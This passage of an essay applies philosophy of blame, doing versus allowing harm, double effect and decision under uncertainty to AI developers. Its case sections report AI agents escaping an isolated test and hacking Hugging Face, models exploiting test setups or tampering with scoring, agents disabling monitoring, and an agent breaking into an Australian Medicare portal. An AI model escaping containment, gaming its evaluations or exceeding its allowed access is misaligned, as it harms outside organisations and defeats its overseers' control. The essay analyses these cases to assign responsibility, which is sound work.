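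2. People can't simply choose what to believe. They are to blame for not knowing only if this results from something they did or failed to do earlier, such as skipping an inspection, and they are to blame for that.
3. If they didn't know at the time that the earlier act was wrong, the first two premises apply to it as well.
4. This can't go back forever. If anyone is to blame, the chain must start with something the person did while knowing it was wrong.
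5. People seldom do what they know at the time to be wrong.
6. So people are seldom to blame for the wrongs they do in ignorance.

People are good at persuading themselves that a shortcut is acceptable just this once, so the fifth premise is not as charitable as it may look. Rosen's version is that we can rarely tell from the outside whether someone acted against their own judgement or changed their mind at the last moment. He concluded that we should seldom be confident that anyone is to blame.

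William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 by disputing the second premise. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sees nothing wrong with how he treats people. Potter may never have corrupted his judgement by knowingly doing wrong, but he is intelligent and has had plenty of chances to reconsider. FitzPatrick held that people are to blame for their ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to correct it but failed to because of vices such as arrogance, laziness or contempt for other views.

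Neil Levy objected that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they can see a reason to do, and Potter sees no reason to change his mind. This objection is strongest for people nobody has challenged. An executive whose staff have written to her about a danger has been given a reason to reconsider, even if she finds it weak.

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith had already distinguished blame for failing to learn something from blame for the harm that results. In her example, a doctor fails to keep up with his medical journal, and so does not know that a high concentration of oxygen can blind premature babies. He gives it to one, who goes blind. Smith thought the doctor could be to blame for not reading the journal, but doubted that he deserved additional blame for blinding the child. Her example also makes the fifth premise less plausible, because most professionals have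 at some time put off reading or checking something while knowing perfectly well that they shouldn't.

Suppose a developer releases an AI agent without testing whether it tries to get round its restrictions, and it does so and people die. If she cut the test to meet a deadline, knowing that she ought to run it, even Zimmerman and Rosen can blame her. If nobody in the field had thought of such a test, FitzPatrick would probably join them in excusing her. They disagree about a developer who heard a colleague propose the test and sincerely dismissed it as science fiction. Zimmerman and Rosen would look for an earlier moment when she knew she was being closed-minded, and might not find one. FitzPatrick would blame her for being dismissive. On Smith's view, any blame is for refusing the test, and the developer would deserve just as much if the agent had proved harmless.

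FitzPatrick's view seems the best of these for people in charge of dangerous technology, because otherwise the most arrogant developers would have the best excuse. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, appears to hold himself to a similar standard, as he has said that he should have seen AI's risks earlier.

The regress argument also applies less well to people with doubts. A developer who thinks skipping the test might be wrong is unsure rather than ignorant. Alexander Guerrero argued in *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007) that people who are unsure whether an act is seriously wrong may be to blame if they do it without a strong reason.

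This matters for the director because, although she foresaw a catastrophe, she might not have known how large the risk was. Holding back carried a 7.6% risk, and she built because she put the risk of building at 6%. If careful tests would have given 9%, she chose the more dangerous option. She might still be blameless if she tested her system as well as anyone could and got a second opinion from people with nothing to gain. If the 6% came from a meeting where everyone wanted to build, she is in much the same position as the developer who dismissed the test. The figure for the rival needs the same scrutiny, because overestimating the risk from the rival would also make building look safer by comparison.

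### Was the Hugging Face breach foreseeable?

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Weil writes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. KQED explained that the models had instructions to hack, but not to break into another company.

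The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 700 agents. Hugging Face stopped it before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own tests. The agents reached a limited set of internal data and credentials, and Weil calls the cleanup potentially costly.

OpenAI and METR had already published evidence of similar behavior in earlier models. In 2024 OpenAI described a hacking test in which the intended target of its o1 model was not working. The model exploited a mistake in the test's setup to get the answer another way. OpenAI considered this harmless, but noted that the model had gained access to more resources when it could not reach its goal as intended. In June 2025 METR reported that o3, a later OpenAI model, sometimes tampered with the scoring of a task instead of doing it. On one set of research tasks, it cheated in about 30% of attempts. Both cases showed that a model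 under test might break the rules for a better result, though neither model had attacked another company.

Two OpenAI employees also emailed warnings to top executives months before the attack, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). They thought nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The emails were about monitoring, so they don't show that anyone expected the agents to escape, but they gave executives reason to think an escape might go unnoticed, which is close to what happened.

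In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. He adds that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

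Other descriptions make it sound as if the attack was a surprise that alerted OpenAI to the danger. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* says that the developers had not anticipated the escape. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented". According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get round technical controls.

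A harm can be foreseeable the first time it happens, as the fire in Sydney Harbour was, so the attack could have been foreseeable even if Delangue is right that it was unprecedented. OpenAI's decade of warnings is weaker evidence than Bonta suggests, because a general warning about AI-powered cyberattacks covers criminals who use AI as well as agents that escape from tests. The alleged signs of earlier escapes would be far stronger evidence if Bonta can prove them, because managers who know that agents have already escaped can predict from experience that it will happen again.

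Even without those signs, the published evidence from 2024 and 2025 was a reason to expect rule-breaking and to take isolation and monitoring seriously. An attack of some kind was therefore foreseeable. A coordinated attack by 700 agents on this particular company was not, though people who know it happened can easily believe they would have predicted it. None of this proves that OpenAI was negligent, because it did take precautions. Weil lists written rules forbidding such conduct, training meant to make the models follow them, and tight limits on network access. He doubts that a court would find it unreasonable to reduce the safeguards, given what OpenAI knew and the value of testing a less restricted model. The decision to resume the evaluation two days after an alert looks harder to defend.

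The next company whose AI causes a similar incident will find it harder to claim that it couldn't have foreseen it. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in The Straits Times, says it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove that someone could have anticipated such an incident, now that they have begun to happen. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into outside websites during tests. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions an OpenAI report from October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

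Calo's argument still depends on what counts as a similar incident. The breach clearly makes another breach foreseeable. Weil points out that the same escape could have led to an attack on critical infrastructure, so the breach is arguably a warning about that too. Developers have to learn what they can from smaller incidents, because they can't wait for a first catastrophe to make the next one foreseeable.

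### Liability without proof of fault

Weil wants developers to pay for harm like this whether or not anyone can prove they were careless. He first considers extending employers' liability for their staff, known as vicarious liability, to AI agents. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable no matter how carefully it had trained and supervised him. The rule doesn't currently cover AI systems, which have no legal duties of their own.

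If lawmakers changed that, Weil thinks OpenAI would probably be liable for this attack. His analogy is a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm by working the door too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's models resemble the first bouncer because they were trying to get a good score, as OpenAI had asked. METR later concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored, but that is still close to the assigned task. A model that pursued a goal it had picked up by accident in training would be more like the second bouncer, and its developer would probably escape liability. Vicarious liability would therefore be least useful against models with accidental goals, which are the systems that people worried about catastrophe fear most.

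Weil prefers strict liability, which applies to blasting with explosives, crop dusting, and keeping wild animals. These activities remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and he thinks the breach shows that the same is true of developing the most advanced AI. Hugging Face would have been in an unusually good position to sue, because OpenAI had identified itself, had published its decision to weaken the safeguards, and could afford to pay. Without strict liability, though, Hugging Face would still have had to establish what reasonable care means in a field where developers can't verify whether their own models are safe.

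Strict liability might discourage the tests that reveal dangers, because a company that tests a model without safeguards may have more laboratory accidents than one that doesn't test at all. But if strict liability also covers harm after release, the company that doesn't test will be liable for harm from the dangers it missed. A more serious limitation for judging blame is that a strictly liable company pays the same compensation whether it was careful or reckless.

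Strict liability also does little to deter a company from risking a loss larger than it could pay. Weil would require developers to carry insurance. Because this attack came from a test rather than a product, the requirement would start when they use a model internally or even earlier. For risks too large to insure, he proposes punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation, when the actual harm was small. Suppose a test caused $1 million of damage and had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an uninsurable loss of $100 billion. The expected value of that loss is $10 million, which a court could add to the compensation. The sum would need to be higher if most such tests do no damage and so never reach a court.

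A court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, so it would face the same difficulty with tiny probabilities as in Hand's formula. Weil concedes that the risk may have been small in this case, since all the evidence suggested that the models' only goal was to get the answers to the test. But he replies that developers can't guarantee that models' goals will be so narrow in future. According to Weil, bills in Rhode Island and New York would make even a careful developer liable when its AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it. This would apply when neither the user nor anyone who had adapted the system intended the act or was negligent.

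### The lawsuits

Delangue said at the end of July that Hugging Face would not take legal action for the time being. On 29 September 2026, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of breaking California's laws on access to computers. LASST wants a court order against development practices that let agents harm outsiders. The harm LASST says it suffered is indirect. It says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

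LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one suspects. This is a more serious claim than negligence, and missed warning signs would not be enough to prove it. Ignoring the two employees' emails might come closer to proving it, but only if executives suspected that agents would attack outsiders and chose not to find out. Under California's AB 316, OpenAI may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

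Bonta then sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the nuisance claim involves weighing the potential harm of unsafe testing against its social value, a comparison much like Hand's. Bonta also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, though these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. He wants changes to how OpenAI works, repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on whether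 OpenAI had broken California law.

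## Causing harm, allowing it, and accepting it as a side effect

People can foresee both harms they will cause and harms they could prevent but don't. The director has helped cause deaths if she builds her system and it kills people, but has only failed to prevent them if she holds back and the rival's system kills people. Many people would blame her more for building, although on her figures holding back is more dangerous.

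### The boulder

The doctrine of doing and allowing is the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (Woollard 2024) introduces it with a pair of cases that resembles earlier ones by Philippa Foot. In the first, you are driving two badly injured men to hospital when you see a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If you stop to free him, the two men in your car will die. It seems permissible to drive on. In the second, the boulder is blocking the road, and you can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it towards the third man, who will be crushed. That seems wrong, even though two people would live and one would die, just as in the first case.

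Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence, or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence, or remove an obstacle that was holding it back. If you drive past Charlie, you let a boulder that was already rolling continue, but if you push the boulder, you start the sequence that kills him.

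A simpler test, whether the harm would have happened without you, doesn't reliably separate causing harm from allowing it. In Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample, an assassin called Sassan shoots his victim while a colleague watches, ready to fire if Sassan hesitates. The victim would have died anyway, but Sassan plainly killed him. Similarly, the director can't say that she merely allowed a catastrophe because the rival would have launched if she hadn't, though the rival's plans may help to justify what she did.

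### Why the difference might matter

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several defenses of the doctrine that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. In 1989, Warren Quinn argued that our rights against being harmed are stronger than our rights to be helped. He thought that if others were allowed to kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would belong to the community rather than to you. Howard-Snyder objects that Quinn doesn't explain what is special about rights against harm. Many other rules would also give people some say over their bodies, such as one that gave priority to rights over the upper half of the body.

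Woollard tries to explain the difference between causing and allowing harm with the idea of imposition. If you push the boulder, your behaviour intrudes on Charlie's body. But if morality always required you to save him, his needs would intrude on your body and belongings, because you would have to use them for his sake. She thinks people need protection from both kinds of intrusion if their bodies and belongings are to be their own, so there must be rules against harming others and some freedom not to help them. This is a good reason not to demand that an ordinary person spend her life rescuing strangers, but it is a weaker defence for a company that could prevent many deaths by delaying a product, since the delay would not take over anyone's body or life.

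Quinn's view is also about what justifies an act, not directly about blame. The police can enter your home for reasons that would not justify a neighbour in doing so, but if they break in without a good reason, they act at least as badly as the neighbour would. In the same way, someone who lets a person die for no good reason may be as much to blame as a killer. In an example James Rachels gave in 1975, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same to his, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and *Killing and Starving to Death* applies this to people who could give money for famine relief and don't. Quinn could agree that Jones is as wicked as Smith and still hold that killing is harder to justify.

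### The case against the distinction

Consequentialists deny that the difference between doing and allowing matters in itself. One of their arguments is that nobody can define the difference without making it look trivial. Jonathan Bennett proposed that a person brings about a harm if most of the ways she could have moved would have avoided it, and allows it if most of them would have led to it. There are few ways to push a boulder at someone and many ways not to rescue him, but it is hard to believe that the number of ways matters morally. Shelly Kagan argued that the other definitions he examined either misclassify obvious cases or pick out something equally unimportant.

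Bennett also thought that killing usually seems worse than failing to save someone because it is normally easy to avoid killing people and often hard to save them, and we rightly blame people more for harm they could easily have avoided. He saw no difference when saving someone is just as easy. He thought only a muddle could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem similar to "I had nothing to do with it". If he is right, we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do, an idea the philosopher Bernard Williams attacked.

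Quinn replied to Bennett's definition with a case in which, if Henry keeps still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement by Henry will prevent it. Under Bennett's definition, Henry brings about the death by keeping still, though he seems only to allow it. The case is a stronger objection to Bennett's definition than to the doubt about whether any definition could matter morally.

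The strongest argument against distinguishing killing from letting die considers the people at risk. Suppose you must either kill five people or let ten die, all drawn at random from the same population. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, point out that each person in that population is twice as likely to die if you refuse to act, so each would want you to kill the five. Even McMahan (1993), who tries to defend the distinction against some objections in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, has doubts about the intuitions behind it, finding it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than the whole of a life.

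Defenders can reply that Charlie is a particular man rather than a random member of a population. He will live if you leave him alone, and he has no reason to want you to push the boulder. This is a good reply about the boulder, but it works less well against the director, because her system and the rival's threaten the same people, and if her figures are right, each of them is safer if she builds. The doctrine therefore gives a weaker objection to building than it first seems to. This argument does not give her permission to decide for everyone without asking them, and it fails if her figures are wrong.

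### Do people who prefer omissions make a mistake?

Ritov and Baron studied how strongly people prefer harmful omissions to harmful actions. They asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevents it completely but has side effects that kill some children. The students gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they thought the government should still make vaccination compulsory. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 would save lives overall, but only 9% of the students would accept a rate of 9 or more, and 23% would not accept any deaths. When the vaccine killed only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47% accepted a rate of 9.

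In another of their experiments, 40 students said how deadly a flu epidemic would have to be before they would vaccinate their own child. For a vaccine that killed 10 in 100,000 children, the average answer was 2,584 flu deaths in 100,000. One participant in a pilot study said they would feel more responsible if the child died from the vaccine than from the flu, and admitted that this sounded strange.

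In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (1991), Spranca, Minsk and Baron asked 57 students to judge John, a tennis player whose opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. John hopes that the opponent will eat it and be too ill to play well. In one version, he recommends the dressing. In another, the opponent orders it himself and John says nothing. Thirty-seven students rated his silence as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and only one rated it as worse. Most of those who made the distinction said that John did more to cause the illness when he recommended the dressing. *Omission bias*, a preregistered replication with 313 participants, again found that people judged harm through action to be more immoral than harm through inaction.

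Spranca and colleagues also described an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage and a treatment that prevents this but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. In 13% of comparisons, participants rated doing nothing above the treatment. When the researchers swapped the two risks, participants preferred the more dangerous treatment in only 2% of comparisons. The preference for doing nothing also appeared when participants imagined being the patient.

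Baron and his colleagues call this pattern omission bias and consider it an error. People who do harm usually intend it more than people who let it happen, so it is usually sensible to judge them more harshly. On this view, the mistake is to do so even when the intentions and consequences are equal. A defender of the doctrine could answer that the participants were expressing a moral view that the researchers reject.

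The defender has a good case about compulsory vaccination, because the side effects would kill some children who would otherwise have lived, much as pushing the boulder would kill Charlie. Participants accepted far more risk when the vaccine would kill only children who would have died anyway, which suggests that they objected to killing the other children rather than to acting in general. It is much harder to defend parents who refuse a vaccine for their own child until the disease is hundreds of times deadlier than the vaccine. The same child faces both dangers, so refusing protects nobody's rights. They may be trying to avoid regret, but Ritov and Baron call that a kind of selfishness, because the risk of death falls on the child. Quinn's theory doesn't support the students who excused John's silence either, since John had no justification for keeping quiet.

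The director would resemble these parents if she held back only to avoid feeling responsible for a catastrophe. She would have a better reason if she doubted her estimates or thought she had no right to impose the risk.

### Taking a protection away

Some cases are hard to classify as either doing or allowing harm. In one of McMahan's examples, a firefighter has put up a net to catch a person jumping from a burning building. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, the enemy seems to have killed the jumper, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, she seems only to have let the jumper die. On the usual reading, Foot's account treats both as allowing harm, because both removed an obstacle to the harm, while Quinn's treats both as doing harm, because both acted.

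McMahan thinks that people who remove a protection merely allow the resulting harm if they provided the protection themselves and it either still needs something from them or has not yet begun to work. The firefighter meets both conditions, because the net was hers and nobody had landed in it. The enemy doesn't meet the first, because he removed someone else's net.

Samuel Rickless objects that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement, and that a passer-by who moved the net to save more people would only be allowing the death. Woollard answers with two cases without malice. In both, a man needs a net to save his wife from another burning building. If he moves his own net, he allows the jumper to die, but if he takes the jumper's net, he does harm. Ownership therefore seems to matter as well as motive.

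But suppose the man pulls his own net away only because the heat might damage its expensive frame. Many people would call that murder. Woollard holds that he still only allows the death, even though he acts. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put all such cases in a separate category between doing and allowing. Whichever label we choose, Quinn's point about blame applies here too. The man's reason is so poor that he is hardly less to blame for having only allowed the death.

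An engineer at an AI company might be in a similar position if she checks every action a dangerous agent proposes before it can go ahead. If she resigns, she stops providing a protection that depends on her continued work, so on McMahan's account she allows any harm that follows. She should still give enough notice for someone to replace her. If she had instead written an automatic shut-off that worked without her, and deleted it from the company's computers on her last day, she would be much more like the enemy who took the net.

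If the company cancels the checks to save money, it too seems merely to allow the harm under McMahan's test, since it provided the checks and they needed continuous work. But that can't be a full account of the company's role, because the company also made the agent, whereas the firefighter didn't start the fire.

### When an omission deserves blame

Failing to act can be a cause in the sense that Porter and colleagues use. If you go away for a month without arranging for anyone to water your houseplants, and they die, your failure to water them is a cause because the other conditions would not have killed the plants without it. Your neighbours' failure to water them is also a cause by this test, and so is everyone else's, but we blame you because you were supposed to look after the plants. So to blame someone for an omission, we normally need to show that they had a duty to act.

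Some duties come with a role. In 1902 an English court convicted a railway gatekeeper called Pittwood of manslaughter. He had gone to lunch and left a level-crossing gate open, and a train killed a man on the crossing. Promises can create duties too, especially when other people rely on them. If a stranger goes swimming after you offer to watch her child, you can't just leave, because she has stopped watching the child herself. Similarly, if a company promises to monitor its AI agents, people who trust the promise may not take precautions of their own.

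A person can also have a duty to act because they created the danger. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep holding a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. He had not meant to start the fire, but once he knew about it, he had to do what he could, even if that was only to call the fire brigade.

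Most people would also blame a stranger who ignored a drowning child, though common-law countries generally would not punish him. He has no special role and has promised nothing, but he could save a life with little trouble. His duty to help weakens as helping becomes harder, whereas someone who created the danger can't so easily use the effort as an excuse.

### A danger of one's own making

Suppose a developer releases an AI system in March and learns in June that it can help people attack hospitals' computers. She could withdraw it but does nothing, and attacks follow. She might say she merely allowed the attacks.

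The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which someone puts poison in a teapot in the morning and could still warn the person who will drink from it in the afternoon. If she says nothing, she allows the morning's poisoning to become a killing, but her silence is not a second killing. Jason Hanna argues that her duty to warn is stronger than an ordinary duty to rescue. If she must choose between warning her victim and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems she must warn the victim. However, she may not run over an unconscious man blocking the road, even to reach five people who are about to drink the poison. So letting people die from one's own earlier act seems harder to justify than letting them die from other causes, but easier to justify than killing them now.

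Ingmar Persson objects that caring more about one's own wrongs than about other people's is self-indulgent. He has a point about the five drowning strangers, since it is strange that four more people should die so that someone can undo her own crime. But his objection does not excuse the developer for doing nothing, because he is questioning whether people should help their own victims before other people, and she is not helping anyone else.

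The developer could argue that the system makes its own choices, so its actions begin a new sequence of events that isn't hers. Quinn describes a man on a train who sees someone tied to the track ahead. The man could stop the train but doesn't, because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the man kills the person, even though he stays in his seat, because the train is running on his behalf. An AI agent that does harm while carrying out a task its developer gave it is much like this train. The comparison is weaker if a thief copies the system and uses it for his own purposes, though the developer may then be to blame for poor security. Woollard argues that how the distinction between causing and allowing harm applies to the designers and users of machines depends partly on norms that people have not yet settled.

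The developer therefore can't separate what she failed to do in June from her release of the system in March. If she had a good reason to release it and could not have known about the danger, she may not be to blame for the release. She would still have had a duty in June to withdraw the system, or at least to warn the hospitals. The director likewise takes on duties by building her system. She has to watch it, tell others about its faults and shut it down if she can, and these duties are clearer for her than they would be for a bystander.

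### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and after failing to get non-public data from another agency, it found a way to make the website's server follow its instructions. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

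OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email the next day, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. He said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

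We need to judge the break-in and the delay separately. If Quinn is right about the train, the break-in was something OpenAI did through its agent. Nobody seems to have ordered it, so blame depends on whether OpenAI took enough care to restrict and monitor the agent. The damage appears to have been small.

The delay in reporting the breach was an omission. OpenAI may not have known about the breach until August, though perhaps it should have looked sooner. From 12 August at the latest, it could not use ignorance as an excuse. OpenAI had not created the weakness in the portal, but it had a duty to tell the owner because its agent had used the weakness to break in, just as a driver who scrapes a parked car should leave a note. Services Australia could not repair the weakness until it knew about it, and someone else might have found it in the meantime. Albanese said there was no evidence so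 far of a broader compromise, so the delay may have done no further harm.

The need to check what had happened before reporting a break-in to a foreign government might justify a delay of several days. It is hard to see how it could justify four weeks, since the warning was an email and OpenAI could have sent more details later. The government was also slow, but that does not excuse OpenAI, because most of the government's delay came after OpenAI had written.

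### Harm as a side effect

OpenAI said of the agents that searched Australian government websites that "our models took actions we did not intend". Intention is central to the doctrine of double effect, which says when a person may do something that will have both good and bad effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version by Joseph Mangan from 1949, with four conditions:

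1. The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason to permit the bad effect.

Suppose a pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill some people who live next door. If he would be glad to learn that they had all left beforehand, he doesn't intend their deaths, and the bombing may be permissible if destroying the factory is important enough. A pilot who bombs the houses to frighten the enemy into surrender fails the third condition, because he intends the deaths as a means of winning. An AI researcher who let an agent attack a hospital in the hope that governments would then regulate AI would fail it for the same reason.

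A developer who causes a catastrophe by accident easily meets the second and third conditions, but the fourth, called the proportionality condition, still applies. *Double Effect, Principle or Doctrine of* explains that modern versions often keep only two requirements, that the person doesn't intend the harm and that there is a proportionate reason for bringing it about. Showing that the developer didn't intend the harm doesn't show that the reason was good enough.

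Consider a company whose new system will save office workers some time but has a 1% chance of killing a million people. The company doesn't want anyone to die, but the risk amounts to an expected 10,000 deaths, and saving office workers time is nowhere near a serious enough reason to accept it. If the system would instead prevent more deaths than that, the company would have a much stronger reason, though it would still have to ask whether the people at risk are the people who benefit. Michael Walzer, writing about war in 1977, argued that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths as well as not intend them, even at some risk to themselves. By the same reasoning, a company can't call a risk proportionate if it could reduce that risk by testing for another three months, unless the delay would do comparable harm.

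The director meets the conditions about intention. A catastrophe would not stop the rival, so it is neither her aim nor her means. Her reason for building is also far more serious than profit, since she wants to reduce the chance of the same kind of disaster. But whether that reason is good enough depends on what else she could have done. On her figures, building was safer only because the parties were unlikely to agree on a pause. If the chance of agreement had been above 50%, holding back would have been safer, and she could not have justified building as a way to reduce the danger.

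## What one may do when the outcome is uncertain

Whether the director had a good enough reason to build depends on what makes a choice right when the outcome is uncertain. Building may have been right if it was the safer option given her evidence, or only if it was actually safer. Doctors and rescuers face the same question on a smaller scale, and philosophers have mostly debated it using such cases.

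### Three drugs and three floodgates

*Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) describes a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. In a later version by Michael Zimmerman, drug B is certain to cure John partially. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. If she gives him nothing, the complaint will be permanent.

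Holly Smith's *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011) gives Zimmerman's figures for this case. A complete cure is worth 50, a partial cure 40, permanent illness 0 and death −100. An option's expected value is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added together.

| Option | Possible results | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% complete cure, 50% death | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25 |
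| Drug B | Partial cure | 40 |
| Drug C | 50% complete cure, 50% death | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25 |
| No drug | Permanent illness | 0 |

Almost everyone thinks that Jill should give John drug B. Yet she knows that it is not the best drug for him, because one of the other drugs, A or C, would cure him completely.

In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) gives an example with the same structure, which he credits to Donald Regan. Flood water is rising towards ten miners, who are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B, and there is time to close only one of three floodgates. Closing gate 1 saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing gate 2 does the reverse. Closing gate 3 saves nine of them in either case. Closing gate 1 or gate 2 would save five miners on average, so the rescuer should close gate 3, although this is certain to lose a life that she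 could have saved. Choosing whatever is most likely to turn out best would be a mistake, because that would rule out gate 3, which has no chance of being best.

### What Jill ought to do

On the objective view, a person ought to do what is in fact best. If drug A happens to be the cure, Jill ought to give it to John, even though she has no way of knowing that it is the cure. On the prospective view, she ought to do what is best given her evidence, which is to give him drug B. On the subjective view, she ought to do whatever she believes is best. This view is too generous to people with foolish beliefs. If prejudice led a book reviewer to think he ought to write an inaccurate and inflammatory review, he would be obliged to write it.

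In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Zimmerman defends the prospective view by considering a conscientious person, who never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give John drug B. But if the objective view were correct, she would know that this was wrong, because she knows that another drug is better. Zimmerman concludes that the objective view is mistaken.

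Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, defends the objective view. In his example, Chen stands by a light switch while Gomez looks for her wallet. All Chen's evidence indicates that flipping the switch will just turn on the light, but someone has connected it to a bomb that will kill twenty people. Graham argues that Chen does wrong if she flips it, though many people would disagree. He thinks she is not to blame, just as someone who wrongly takes your jacket from a cloakroom is not to blame if it looks exactly like their own. He adds that she would deserve blame if she refused to flip the switch, because as far as she knows she would be refusing to help someone when helping required no sacrifice.

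Critics also complain that an objective theory is no use to people who lack the facts. Graham answers that such people can combine it with a theory of how to decide under uncertainty. A selfish man who thinks that only pleasure makes his life go well can use that view to compare gambles, even though the view is not about his evidence. Similarly, a conscientious person can consider how good or bad each possible result would be and how likely it is.

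Graham had applied similar reasoning to Jill's case in 2010, arguing that a conscientious person tries to avoid the gravest wrongs as well as to do what is right. Giving drug B is certain to be a small wrong, but guessing between A and C has an even chance of killing John. The reviewer of Zimmerman's later book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* accepts that a reply like this is possible, but finds it odd that Jill would have to think "I know this is wrong" while giving a patient a harmless drug.

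Smith thinks Zimmerman's argument also defeats his own view. She imagines a doctor, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. If he does nothing, the patient might lose the use of her right foot. One treatment might disable her left hand, and another her right hand, which would be worse still. Harry has no idea how likely any of this is, but a reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. The colleague may know, for instance, that the danger to the left hand is only 1%. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor who knew only what Harry knows would still do nothing rather than risk the patient's hands. On the prospective view, he would then be doing something he knows is wrong, just as Jill would on the objective view.

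She also asks why certainty should matter so much. Suppose philosophical arguments have made Jill 99.998% sure that the objective view is correct. Zimmerman would still tell her to give drug B, though she would be almost sure that this was wrong. It is hard to see why a conscientious person may do what she is almost sure is wrong but may never do what she is completely sure is wrong.

Zimmerman responded to Harry's case by revising his view so that a person's obligations depend on the justified beliefs she has actually formed, rather than on everything her evidence would support. Harry has no justified estimate of the risks, so he may follow a more cautious rule. If he then works out the odds, the revised view implies that he has changed what he ought to do, but most of us would say that he has found out what he ought to do. Similarly, on this view, a developer who has not run a safety test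 does not yet have the obligation that the results would give her. Zimmerman can reply that she may be obliged to run the test, but it is more natural to say that she should run it because she may learn that she ought not to release the system.

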